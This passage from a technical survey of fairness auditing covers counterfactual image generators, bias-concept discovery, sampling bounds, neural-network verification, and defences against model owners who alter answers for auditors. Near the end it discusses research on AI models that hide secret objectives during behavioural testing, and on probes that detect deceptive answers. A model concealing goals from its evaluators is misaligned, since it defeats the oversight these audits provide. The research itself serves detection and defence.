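An auditor can also change the attribute in the image, rather than erase it from the activations, and check whether the classifier's decision changes. Sex is not a separate field in an X-ray that the auditor can edit, so the auditor needs a generator that can make two versions of an image that differ only in the attribute, called counterfactuals. If the classifier's score changes and nothing else in the image has, the decision depends on the attribute.

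The second condition is hard to meet. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to draw skin lesions. This kind of model builds an image by gradually removing noise. Theirs had seven adjustable settings for features that dermatologists check, such as pigmentation, visible blood vessels and a blue-white veil. To test a classifier, the team changed one setting from 0 to 1, kept the starting noise and the other six settings fixed, and recorded the change in the classifier's melanoma score.

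A separate network, trained on experts' labels, measured what had changed in the images. The pigmentation setting raised pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the blue-white veil by 7.2 and streaks by 3.2. The blood-vessel setting made another feature, the pigment network, less visible. Before colour correction, about 80% of one set of generated images had colours outside the range of 99% of real ones. An auditor who assumed that each setting changed only one feature would have misread the results.

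The same difficulty would arise with a setting for sex on a chest X-ray. Raising it might also change the apparent age, heart size or the patient's position. The auditor would need an independent network to measure each of these.

Rahman and colleagues also wanted positive controls, so they trained classifiers to detect a single known feature and checked whether the audit identified it. For the blue-white veil, they trained a classifier to separate images with high and low estimated values. But only 41 of 33,126 images had a value of 0.5 or more, and the high and low groups differed more in blood vessels (1.22 standard deviations) than in the veil (0.33).

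The control had therefore probably learned to detect blood vessels more than the veil. The audit found that the blood-vessel setting raised the control's score by 4.9 and the veil setting by only 1.2, so it failed the test the team set in advance. TCAV, an older method that tests how sensitive a classifier is to a concept's direction in activation space, passed with the same control. Its success was circular because its examples of the veil came from the same flawed labels.

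The team then built better controls by pairing images that differed greatly in one feature but hardly at all in the other six. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 controls, while TCAV did so in 11. With labels from the second network, the audit succeeded in all 12 controls for three features, but the fourth had too few image pairs to test. For the hospital, a control trained to recognise women would need images of women and men of similar age and health, taken in the same way. Otherwise it might learn to recognise age or illness.

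As a negative control, Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These had learned nothing about melanoma, but 13% of the tests on them still showed a significant positive response to a setting. The team therefore compared the size of the responses, dividing each by the normal spread of that classifier's scores. On this scale, the pigmentation setting raised the scores of six real melanoma classifiers by 1.01 on average and those of the shuffled classifiers by 0.23. This is fairly convincing evidence that melanoma classifiers respond to the whole set of changes the setting produces, but it can't isolate pigmentation as the cause.

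### Finding an attribute without group labels

All these tests require the auditor to know which attribute to look for, and most need its value for each patient. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for suspicious concepts using only the correct answers to the classifier's main task. They reason that a classifier's errors reveal what it relies on. If a network recognises waterbirds partly by the sea behind them, it will tend to miss waterbirds photographed on land and to mistake land birds by the sea for waterbirds.

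The method works on one class at a time:

1. Cut patches from the images that the network assigns to the class, and record their activations.
2. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to find a short list of concept directions, such that adding positive amounts of them approximately reproduces each patch's activations.
3. For each misclassified image, calculate how its activations a would have to change to make the right answer more likely, and take one step that way: a′ = a − η∇L. Here L is the classification loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to the activations, and η is the size of the step.
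4. Record which concepts are active before and after the step.

The score for a concept is

S = (share of missed images where it switches on + share of false alarms where it switches off) / 2

where each share is a net figure, so changes in the opposite direction count against it. If correcting the errors adds "sea" to 70% of missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of false alarms, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts above 0.55 as likely biases. Evidence from the bird itself should change less consistently, since a missed waterbird still has a waterbird's body.

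To test whether the flagged concepts affected the network's decisions, they removed those concepts from the activations without retraining the network. The table gives the accuracy for the group with the most errors, such as waterbirds on land.

| Task | Original network | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or land birds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| Blond hair or not | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

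The result for birds is strong, and the most suspicious concepts showed backgrounds such as sea and vegetation. The hair task is closer to the hospital's problem because its known bias was gender. The flagged concepts were only weakly associated with gender and seemed to capture the shape and length of hair, so the auditor would have found a proxy for gender without learning that gender was the issue. Removing these concepts helped, but the results of removing random concepts varied so much between runs that the comparison is less certain.

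The hospital's auditor could run this method on the DenseNet, whose final activations are never negative, as the factorisation requires. The auditor might find a visible proxy, such as a breast implant or a marker on the image, and could then label and test it. But the method needs enough errors to analyse, and Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that it works poorly for attributes spread across an image. Race in chest X-rays is such an attribute, so finding no suspicious concepts would be very weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use race.

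## Bounding the attribute's effect by sampling and by proof

An auditor who finds no sign that decisions depend on a protected attribute may still have missed some dependence. Random queries can put an upper limit on that dependence for a stated population, and for small networks a verifier can sometimes prove a result for every possible input. Both approaches assume that the audited model is the one deployed, so neither covers a model that its owner changes after the audit.

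The assumption applies to how the model runs as well as to its weights. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) gave language models the same prompts in batches of eight and one at a time, and checked whether each answer revealed a planted secret. The secret leaked under at least one condition in 2,658 cases, and under only one condition in 342 of these. An auditor should therefore query a model under the settings its users will have.

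### What random queries certify

To bound the error in a measured demographic parity gap, an auditor can start with each group's rate of favourable decisions. With n people sampled from a group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in that group's rate, for any classifier and any population:

P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of failure for each group. Setting the right side to 0.025 gives t = √(ln 80 / 2,000) = 0.047. At 95% confidence, both measured rates are within 0.047 of their true values, and the measured gap is within 0.094 of the true gap. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the two averages lowers the second bound to 0.061. Even so, a measured gap of 0.03 would be compatible with a true gap of 0.09. Halving the bound takes four times as many people.

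Flip invariance allows a tighter bound when the auditor finds no violations. A lender's auditor could draw 3,000 past applicants at random, change the recorded sex of each, and compare the decisions. If the change would affect a share p of applicants, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The auditor can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that the change affects less than about 0.1% of applicants. Among a million applicants, that could still be almost 1,000 people.

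Each statement covers only the population sampled. The parity bound applies to patients or applicants like those in the sample, and the flip bound applies to applicants like those in the lender's records. If the auditor invented applicants by filling in each entry at random, the 0.1% would be a share of invented applicants, and the share among real applicants could be much higher.

### Small groups and many attributes

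The average can be low even when a problem affects everyone in a small group. If the classifier treated women and men differently only among applicants over 90, and these made up 0.05% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them 22% of the time. A group that makes up 1% of applicants would have about 30 members in the sample. Even if none of their decisions changed, the upper bound on the share of changed decisions in that group would be 9.5%.

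To establish the 0.1% bound separately for 100 groups, the auditor would need 3,000 people from each. For all 100 bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 7,600 people per group, or 760,000 in total.

Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands give 40 groups. Measuring the gap between every pair to within 0.094 takes about 1,700 people per group, or 67,000 altogether, compared with 2,000 for sex alone. If the smallest group makes up 0.1% of the population and the auditor can't select people by group, finding 1,700 of its members would mean sampling about 1.7 million people.

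Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to reduce the number of queries by choosing them as the audit proceeds. Direct sampling of k groups needs a number of queries proportional to k/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Their method, ALeBi, uses cross-group queries, in which the auditor submits one person from each group and the model's owner returns only the differences between the decisions. If the two groups are women and men, the answer is 1 if the model accepts the woman and rejects the man, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both. The average answer equals the difference in acceptance rates, however the auditor pairs people, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages.

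ALeBi saves queries by assuming that the model belongs to a known class, such as linear classifiers:

1. List the patterns of answers that models in the class could produce.
2. Draw a random set of people, one from each group.
3. Query the owner only if the remaining patterns disagree about the answer.
4. Discard every pattern that the answer contradicts, and repeat.

With high probability, the pattern left at the end is wrong on at most a fraction ε of such sets. Two answers can differ by at most 2, so the estimated gap is then off by at most 2ε. The number of random sets needed grows with D/ε, where D measures the complexity of the class, instead of with 1/ε², and many of these sets need no query.

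Ajarra and Basu also prove that any such method needs roughly max(D, min(s, 1/ε)) queries. Here s is the largest number of sets for which the class allows an isolated exception, a pattern that differs from a common reference on that set alone. When a class allows many isolated exceptions, the auditor has to check many sets individually, so choosing queries cleverly saves little.

They tested ALeBi on COMPAS, German credit and student data, using linear models, random forests and small neural networks. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated the gap more accurately than direct sampling did. It also identified groups with larger gaps, such as people in COMPAS with several prior arrests. In a COMPAS test with two groups and a linear model, its error was 0.00002. This error must be measured against the gap within the dataset, since data on a few thousand people can't determine the gap in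 a wider population so precisely.

The guarantee also fails if the model is outside the assumed class. Nobody has a manageable list of the patterns that a large X-ray network could produce, so the hospital's auditor is safer using Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the model.

### Proof over every input

Sampling can't establish that a classifier never treats two people differently because of their sex. This property is called flip invariance over a whole domain, or individual fairness. A verifier tries to prove it from the network's weights, without running the network on every pair.

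FairQuant, the tool that Kim and colleagues developed, works with ranges of inputs. Their example is the small hiring network described earlier. With s for the interview score, g for gender (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and e for years of experience, its two units are:

h₁ = max(0, 2s + 0.5g + 1.2e)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e)

The classifier accepts an applicant if its output, 0.2h₁ − h₂, is above zero. FairQuant computes lower and upper limits on this output over a whole region of applicants, once with g = 0 and once with g = 1. The limits may be wider than the true range but never narrower. If both ranges are above zero, or both are below, every pair in the region gets the same decision, and FairQuant certifies the region. If one range is above zero and the other below, every pair gets different decisions, and FairQuant refutes the region. Otherwise it splits the region in two along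 the input with the largest estimated effect on the output and checks each part the same way.

| Interview score | Output range for women | Output range for men | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −0.20 to 2.64 | −0.80 to 2.37 | Undecided, so split |
| 4 to 5 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | Certified, 12 of 30 pairs |

Splitting the remaining region certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. That leaves the 12 pairs with scores of 1 or 2. Calculating the network's decisions for each of these pairs shows that it accepts the woman and rejects the man in six of them, so it is fair for 24 of the 30 pairs.

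Real domains are too large to split down to single pairs. One of the German credit networks has more than 435 trillion possible inputs. FairQuant therefore stops after 20 splits. From the 15th split on, it samples up to ten inputs from each undecided region and stops splitting the region if it finds a violation. The region still counts as undecided, because other pairs in it may be fair.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on 32 networks with a limit of 30 minutes each. The ranges in the table cover all the networks trained on each dataset.

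| Data and attribute | Networks | Inputs | Units | Time | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 16 | 18–300 | 0.4–71 s | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% |
| German credit, age | 5 | 20 | 9–124 | 0.3–32 s | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% |
| Adult income, sex | 12 | 13 | 10–200 | 1 s–8 min | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 6 | 24–10,000 | 0.01–101 s | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% |

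FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks, so none was individually fair over its whole domain. The number of units was a poor guide to how hard a network was to analyze. FairQuant fully resolved a COMPAS network with 10,000 units and six inputs in under two minutes, but left 81% of the domain undecided for an income network with 128 units and 13 inputs.

The certified percentages are proven minimum shares of possible inputs, not of people. They count every combination of values equally, including combinations that hardly anyone has. A network that is 99.8% certified could still treat a sizeable group of real applicants unfairly if they are concentrated in the other 0.2%. Kim and colleagues say the method could weight inputs by how common they are, which would require a model of the population.

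Other tools certify one person at a time. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested two networks with 24 and 50 units on the Adult income data. With every input but sex held fixed, they certified that changing sex would not change the prediction for 89% and 87% of the people tested, in under a second each. For a binary attribute, running the network once with each value would show the same thing. Verification becomes useful when the other inputs may vary too, because there are then infinitely many inputs to check. As they let those inputs vary more, the certified shares fell to 22% and 27%, and verification took 99 seconds per person on the larger network.

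Chen, Ladner and colleagues also applied verification to small language models in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2026). They turned the Adult records into sentences and tried to prove that swapping gendered words couldn't change a predicted income. They succeeded for 90% of 50 sentences with an eight-block transformer but only 12% with a ten-block one, although both predicted income with 88% accuracy. They can't tell whether the deeper model is less fair or just harder to verify. An auditor should therefore never report an uncertified input as a violation without finding a swap that changes the prediction.

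### Proxies and images

These proofs concern an input column, so the lender that uses only postcodes would pass at once, despite its parity gap of 0.5. Adding race to the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a proof about the race column doesn't show how the network uses the postcode. Similarly, if a table has one column for sex and another that contains "husband" or "wife", changing the first doesn't change the second. The auditor could require the columns to change together, but would have to decide which other facts about a person should change with them.

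An X-ray has no such column, so a proof would again need a generator G, which draws an X-ray from a setting z for sex and a list u of everything else. The claim to prove would be

f(G(1, u)) = f(G(0, u)) for every u in a stated range

The verifier would have to handle the generator and the classifier together. The auditor would also need evidence, which the proof can't supply, that G can produce the X-rays that real patients have and that z changes only sex.

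In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021), Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues came close to this for photographs of faces. Their generator turns a photograph into a list of numbers and back without loss. They found a direction for pale skin by subtracting the average list for photographs without pale skin from the average for those with it. Moving a photograph's numbers a limited distance either way along this direction gives a continuous range of faces that differ mainly in skin tone.

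They then trained a network to give all the faces in such a range similar activations, and added random noise to make its decisions more stable. By sampling the noise many times, they computed how far apart the activations could be and how far an activation could move without changing the decision. If the first distance is smaller, every face in the range gets the same decision, with a small stated chance that this conclusion is wrong.

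For a network that detects smiles, Peychev and colleagues certified 98.0% of 312 test photographs for skin tone, compared with 0.6% under ordinary training. Accuracy hardly changed, at 85.9% and 86.3%. These results show that certificates for images are possible, but the hospital couldn't apply the method to its existing classifier. Peychev and colleagues trained their network for the purpose, and the certificate covers only the version with added noise. They acknowledge that the range may omit images that a person would consider similar.

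The direction itself may mix attributes, as the settings in the melanoma audit did. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) reports that when two attributes are correlated in the training data, moving an image along the direction for one also changes the other. A certificate for such a direction would cover a mixture of changes but might not cover a change in sex alone.

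Image size is also an obstacle. Most of the photographs in this study were 64 by 64 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes an image-generator benchmark with images of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, say that one common type of generator is large, reproduces complex scenes poorly and is hard to verify. A proof for a full chest X-ray network therefore still seems unlikely in the near future.

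### Finding a violation, bounding violations and proving there are none

Feng and Stiller distinguish three things an audit can do: find a violation, bound how common violations are, and prove that none exist. They studied language models that might reveal a secret, but the same distinctions apply to a classifier that might treat two people differently.

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the classifier on the two inputs and comparing the decisions, but finding one can be much harder. For the German credit network that FairQuant certified at 99.8%, an earlier tool found no violations in 30 minutes, while FairQuant found nine in about a second. For images, *Latent Imitator* (2023) reports testing 50,000 pairs of generated faces in an hour and finding about 5,000 in which changing the apparent gender changed a smile detector's output. Because the tool deliberately looks for violations,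 that 10% isn't an estimate of how common they are.

Bounding the frequency of violations requires random sampling, and the number of pairs needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. If 3,000 random pairs contain no violations, the upper bound is about 0.1% whether the domain has a million inputs or 435 trillion. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare violations. At most 0.2% of that German credit network's domain can be unfair, so 256 random pairs would miss every violation at least about 60% of the time.

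Feng and Stiller measured such misses by testing all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each planted secret. In 30 combinations of a secret and a model, at least one prompt revealed the secret. An auditor who checked only 256 random prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of these combinations. When only one prompt revealed the secret, the auditor would need to check 3,892 of the 4,096 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

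Proving that there are no violations requires accounting for every input. An auditor who can only query the model and knows nothing else about it has to test them all, because a model whose only violation is on an untested input would have given the same answers.

Access to the weights lets a verifier rule out whole regions of inputs at once, as FairQuant does, but the general problem remains hard. Feng and Stiller show that, for arbitrary programs with fixed limits on input and running time, deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete. A proposed leak is therefore quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Deciding that no leak exists is co-NP-complete, so if NP ≠ co-NP, as is widely conjectured, some leak-free programs have no short proof of their leak-freedom that an auditor could check quickly. If the program also uses randomness, certifying that no input leaks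 more than, say, 10% of the time is harder still, because the verifier has to account for all the random outcomes for each input.

These results describe the worst case, which a developer can sometimes avoid by design. Feng and Stiller give the example of a trusted filter that replaces every leaking answer with a safe one, which makes a search for leaks unnecessary. For a classifier with a column for sex, the developer could run the network twice on every input, once with each value, and base the decision on the average of the two scores. The recorded sex then can't affect the decision for any input, though a proxy in another column still can.

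## When the model's owner may not cooperate

An audit certificate covers only the model the auditor tested. If the hospital runs the X-ray classifier on its own computers, it can check that the installed file is identical to the audited one. If the developer runs the classifier remotely and sends back only the scores, the hospital cannot do this. The developer might replace the model after the audit, or give the auditor different answers from those it gives other users.

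Something similar seems to have happened outside classification. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The platform then looked cleaner in the regulators' searches than it was for users.

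### How far the gap can grow after an audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large the demographic parity gap can become if the deployed model has to match the audited one only on the cases the auditor checked. Suppose group 0 gets favourable decisions at least as often as group 1. The owner can widen the gap by accepting people in group 0 whom the audited model refused, and refusing people in group 1 whom it accepted. Let N be the number of people in these two categories together, B the number of cases the auditor checks, and s_max the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the cases, the gap can still grow by at least

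max{(N − B) / s_max, 0}

Each check fixes one decision, so after B checks the owner can still make at least N − B of the N useful changes. Each of these changes widens the gap by at least 1/s_max.

Suppose two groups of 500 people each have 200 acceptances, so the certified gap is 0. Group 0 has 300 refusals and group 1 has 200 acceptances, so N = 300 + 200 = 500. If the auditor checks 200 cases, the gap can grow by (500 − 200)/500 = 0.6. For example, if all 200 checks fall on refusals in group 0, the owner can accept the other 100 people refused in that group and refuse everyone in group 1. Group 0 then has 300 acceptances out of 500, and group 1 has none.

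Even 0.6 is optimistic, because a sample of only refusals in one group couldn't have shown that the gap was 0. Verma and colleagues also consider audits that sample both groups equally and have to reflect the model's true gap. If the auditor checks 100 people from each group and finds a gap of exactly 0, their formula shows that the gap could later be 0.8. To keep the possible later gap below 0.05, the auditor would have to check more than 950 of the 1,000 people.

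Population size matters a great deal when the owner may not cooperate, although it hardly affects the precision of a random sample when the owner is honest. If each group had 500,000 people and the same acceptance rates, 200 balanced checks would still allow a gap of 0.9998.

The bound assumes that the owner can deploy any classifier, however inaccurate, as long as it agrees with the audited one on the checked cases. Verma and colleagues justify this by noting that very large networks can memorise arbitrary labels. They also tested less flexible models, by searching for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that still matched the audited answers. The gaps they found were consistently smaller than the bound. On the COMPAS data, where they tested only logistic regression, the gap grew very little once the auditor had checked more than about 50 cases. Choosing cases near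 the model's decision boundary restricted the owner more than choosing them at random, especially for the neural network.

These results are only mildly reassuring for the hospital. A logistic regression has so few weights that 50 fixed answers probably determine most of its behaviour, and the neural network was also small, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. An X-ray network has millions of weights, so it could match several hundred audited answers and still behave very differently on other patients.

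### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

An owner who recognises the auditor's queries doesn't need to replace the model, because changing a few answers during the audit may be enough. In a sample with 200 people from each group, each changed answer moves the measured gap by 0.005, so two changes can hide a gap of 0.01. Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the owner can't tell which answers count:

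1. The auditor and the owner agree on a large set of cases that represents the people the model will serve.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and commits to the answers cryptographically, which prevents later changes.
3. The auditor draws a random sample and reads those answers by private information retrieval, a method for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which entry it is.
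4. The auditor compares the answers to a few check cases with answers obtained elsewhere, for example by using the public service as an ordinary customer.

If the owner alters m of n answers, the chance that k check cases expose it is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the owner fails to recognise a check case. Godinot and colleagues applied this formula to owners who wanted to hide half of their gap. The table gives the results for 50 check cases, in audits that sampled half of the agreed set.

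| Data and attribute | Answers to alter, ordinary audit | Answers to alter, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of altered answers roughly quadruples, but detection depends on the share altered. The number doubles once because the agreed set is twice as large as the sample, which leaves the share unchanged. It doubles again because an owner who doesn't know the sample has to remove the whole gap, instead of half of it, to pass reliably. In the COMPAS example for race, an owner willing to fail the audit about half the time would need to alter only 78 answers. That is 2.8% of the set, the same share as in the ordinary audit, so the check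 cases would still expose the owner only about 68% of the time.

Altered answers are harder to detect when a group is small. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up 8% of cases, so the owner could hide the gap by altering a few answers, and a check of 50 cases would almost never catch the changes.

The cryptography is fast. Retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The main weakness, which Godinot and colleagues acknowledge, is that the owner knows the agreed set and could treat everyone in it differently from other people. A stronger method would let the auditor query the committed model with encrypted inputs of its own choice, but they think it takes too much computation for most uses today.

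### Keeping the auditor's knowledge private

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes another defence. The auditor independently collects cases with correct labels, then flags an owner whose answers disagree with those labels more often than an honest model's would.

An audit that relies on the owner's answers never works if the owner knows what the auditor expects. Some set of answers must look both fair and plausible to the auditor, because otherwise the auditor could have concluded that the owner was unfair without an audit. An owner who knows the auditor's criteria can return such a set. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection, so the auditor has to keep the labelled data private.

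Even with private data, the owner can change some answers undetected, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes an honest model makes. Suppose an honest model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 people, and the auditor allows up to 150 errors to avoid false accusations. The owner can then change at least 50 answers without being flagged. If the two groups have 500 people each, 50 changes are enough to move the measured gap between them by 0.1.

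In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theory, the chance of detection depends on two distances: δ, from the auditor's labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap, and τ, the disagreement the auditor tolerates. If all the models the auditor would accept are equally likely, detection is impossible when δ is 0 and certain when δ equals τ. The published formula for values of δ in between appears to contain a sign error. With two audited cases and δ equal to half of τ, it gives a probability of 1.16, whereas the geometry behind it gives 0.06.

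The experiments don't depend on that formula. Using employment records from Minnesota and the CelebA photographs, the team simulated owners who adjusted their answers to look fair. These owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, in most cases the model's entire gap. When the team enlarged the audit from 100 cases to 5,000, owners could no longer hide any of the gap in smile detection. That task is easy, so an honest owner's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. On the other tasks, owners could still hide some of the gap even in large audits. Chest X-rays are probably closer to those harder tasks, since the disease detectors that Sutariya and Petersen tested had an AUC of only about 0.74.

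### Allowing for updates

Owners also change models for ordinary reasons, such as new data, so a hospital can't reasonably forbid all changes. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes checking possible replacements in advance. The owner declares a class of models it might switch to. The auditor then uses the current model's answers to find one or all of the models in that class that have the same parity gap as the current one.

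To find one suitable model in a finite class F, the auditor needs at most about

(18/ε²) × ln(8|F|/δ)

answers, where |F| is the number of models in the class, ε is the permitted error and δ here is the permitted chance of failure. With 1,000 candidate models, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 86,000 answers. For infinite classes, the number depends on how many different patterns of decisions across the two groups the class can produce. If the class can produce every pattern on samples of any size, no number of answers is enough. The unrestricted owner in the bound by Verma and colleagues has exactly this freedom.

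Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and student data, with a logistic regression that the owner might replace with a neural network or a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees). With 1,000 answers, the error in the estimated gap was 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for the student data, both above their tolerance of 0.005. The auditor also examined only a sample of the possible replacements, so a model outside that sample would need its own check.

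The method relies on the owner to declare the class honestly and deploy only a model the auditor has approved. Even then, an approved replacement could have the same parity gap as the old model but make more errors for women, or encode sex more clearly in its activations. The hospital would therefore have to repeat any other tests it cares about after each update.

### Proofs about a committed model

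Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. A commitment is a short string that the owner computes from the model's weights and publishes. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner can't later find different weights that match it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can then convince anyone that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing them.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses both tools to give each customer a decision and a fairness certificate. The certificate is a distance ε such that everyone whose other characteristics lie within ε of the customer's gets the same decision, whatever their protected attribute. For each possible value of the protected attribute, the owner finds how far the customer's other characteristics would have to move to change the decision. The shortest of these distances is ε.

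Suppose a lender approves an applicant when income + 0.5 × sex is greater than 1, where sex is 0 or 1 and income is on a standardised scale. For an applicant with an income of 2, the decision would change at an income of 1 if sex is 0 and at 0.5 if sex is 1. These thresholds are 1 and 1.5 away from the applicant's income, and ε is the smaller distance, 1. The lender would approve an applicant with an income of 0.8 if sex is 1 but refuse them if sex is 0, so no certificate above 0 is possible for that applicant.

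The proof also shows that the customer's decision came from the committed weights, so an owner who secretly used another model for some customers couldn't produce valid proofs for those customers. On the German credit data, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to generate and used 43.5 kilobytes of storage, and customers could check one in seconds. But the networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of at most eight units each, and Yadav and colleagues say the method may be impractical for very large networks.

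Two later systems handle much larger networks by proving different properties. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the gap between two groups. It calculates this limit from the weights and summary statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes, so the owner doesn't have to prove the model's answer for each person in a dataset. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves that a prediction stays the same for every input close to a given one. The owner searches for suitable bounds outside the proof, which only has to show that they are valid.

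| System | What it proves | Largest network | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | One customer's decision doesn't depend on the attribute, for similar people | About 130 weights | A minute or more |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap between two groups' average scores | 47 million weights | 343 seconds |
| PANDA | One prediction survives small changes to the input | 2.9 million weights | 5 minutes |

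None of them would settle the hospital's question. FairProof, like FairQuant, needs an input column for the attribute and doesn't cover proxies. FairZK bounds only the difference in average scores, not the difference in decisions made with a threshold. Its bound would also probably be too loose for X-rays, because individual pixels vary so much between patients. PANDA covers small changes to every pixel, but an X-ray of a patient of the other sex would differ by much more.

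A proof about a committed model also doesn't cover a particular decision unless the owner proves that the decision came from that model. FairProof provides this second proof for every customer. Zhang and colleagues leave it to other systems, and report that one of these takes 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a language model with 13 billion weights. The owner has to cooperate by running the software, and every customer has to receive the same commitment. But the owner can keep the weights secret, which removes one common reason for refusing an audit.

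### What deeper access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more of a model. For the first task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, and an analysis network estimated each one's parity gap using 4 to 100 queries. The table shows how much each additional resource reduced the average error of the estimate.

| Additional resource | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
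| More queries | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger analysis network | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Deeper access to the classifier | 0.01 to 0.03 |

This is unsurprising, because a parity gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

For the second task, they trained 1,500 classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes returned the answer to a similar input with the opposite prediction. The analysis network did no better than chance at spotting the altered answers from predictions alone, with an AUC of about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer raised it by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. More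 queries helped only up to about 100 per classifier.

These gains bring the average AUC to about 0.69, which is weak evidence about any single answer. If the owner had altered all the answers in a set of 20, and the evidence from each were independent and normally distributed, combining it would raise the AUC to about 0.99. But an owner may need to alter very few answers, as in the example of two in 400, and combining the evidence would then help much less. An auditor who has the weights avoids this problem by running the model independently, though that doesn't show which model the owner deploys.

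Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a more general case for internal access. They argue that testing a model's behaviour can't establish that it lacks a hidden property, such as a secret objective, because a model that conceals the property during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. They propose that developers also provide evidence from probes, from comparisons of the model before and after training, and from activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another and observes the effect on the output.

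This argument, published in May 2026, conflicts less with the results of Goyal and colleagues than it may seem to, because Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural evidence sufficient for claims about demographic bias. That exception is reasonable if the owner gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else. If the owner alters the answers, Seth and Sankarapu's reasoning applies to bias too, because an unfair model can then produce the same record as a fair one.

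Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone, though they cite probes that separated language models' honest answers from deceptive ones with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues found that lie detectors with full access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. This drop matters less for the hospital's auditor, who can train a probe on patients whose sex is known and test it on others from the same population.

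Owners have reasons to limit access other than hiding unfairness. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary queries to work out characteristics of a model, extract some of its training data or copy its abilities. Access to the weights exposes more. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose model might reveal health information about the patients in its training data, in breach of US privacy law. Auditors who work inside a company can get deeper access with less risk of leaks, but they may be less independent than outsiders.

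For a parity gap, the results of Goyal and colleagues partly support the owners' position, because an auditor can ask for more queries instead of access to more layers. More queries can't replace that access when the claim is about activations. A developer who makes such a claim should let the auditor run probes on the activations, if necessary on the developer's own premises. A developer who won't allow this can withdraw the claim and make a narrower one about decisions, which the auditor can test with queries.
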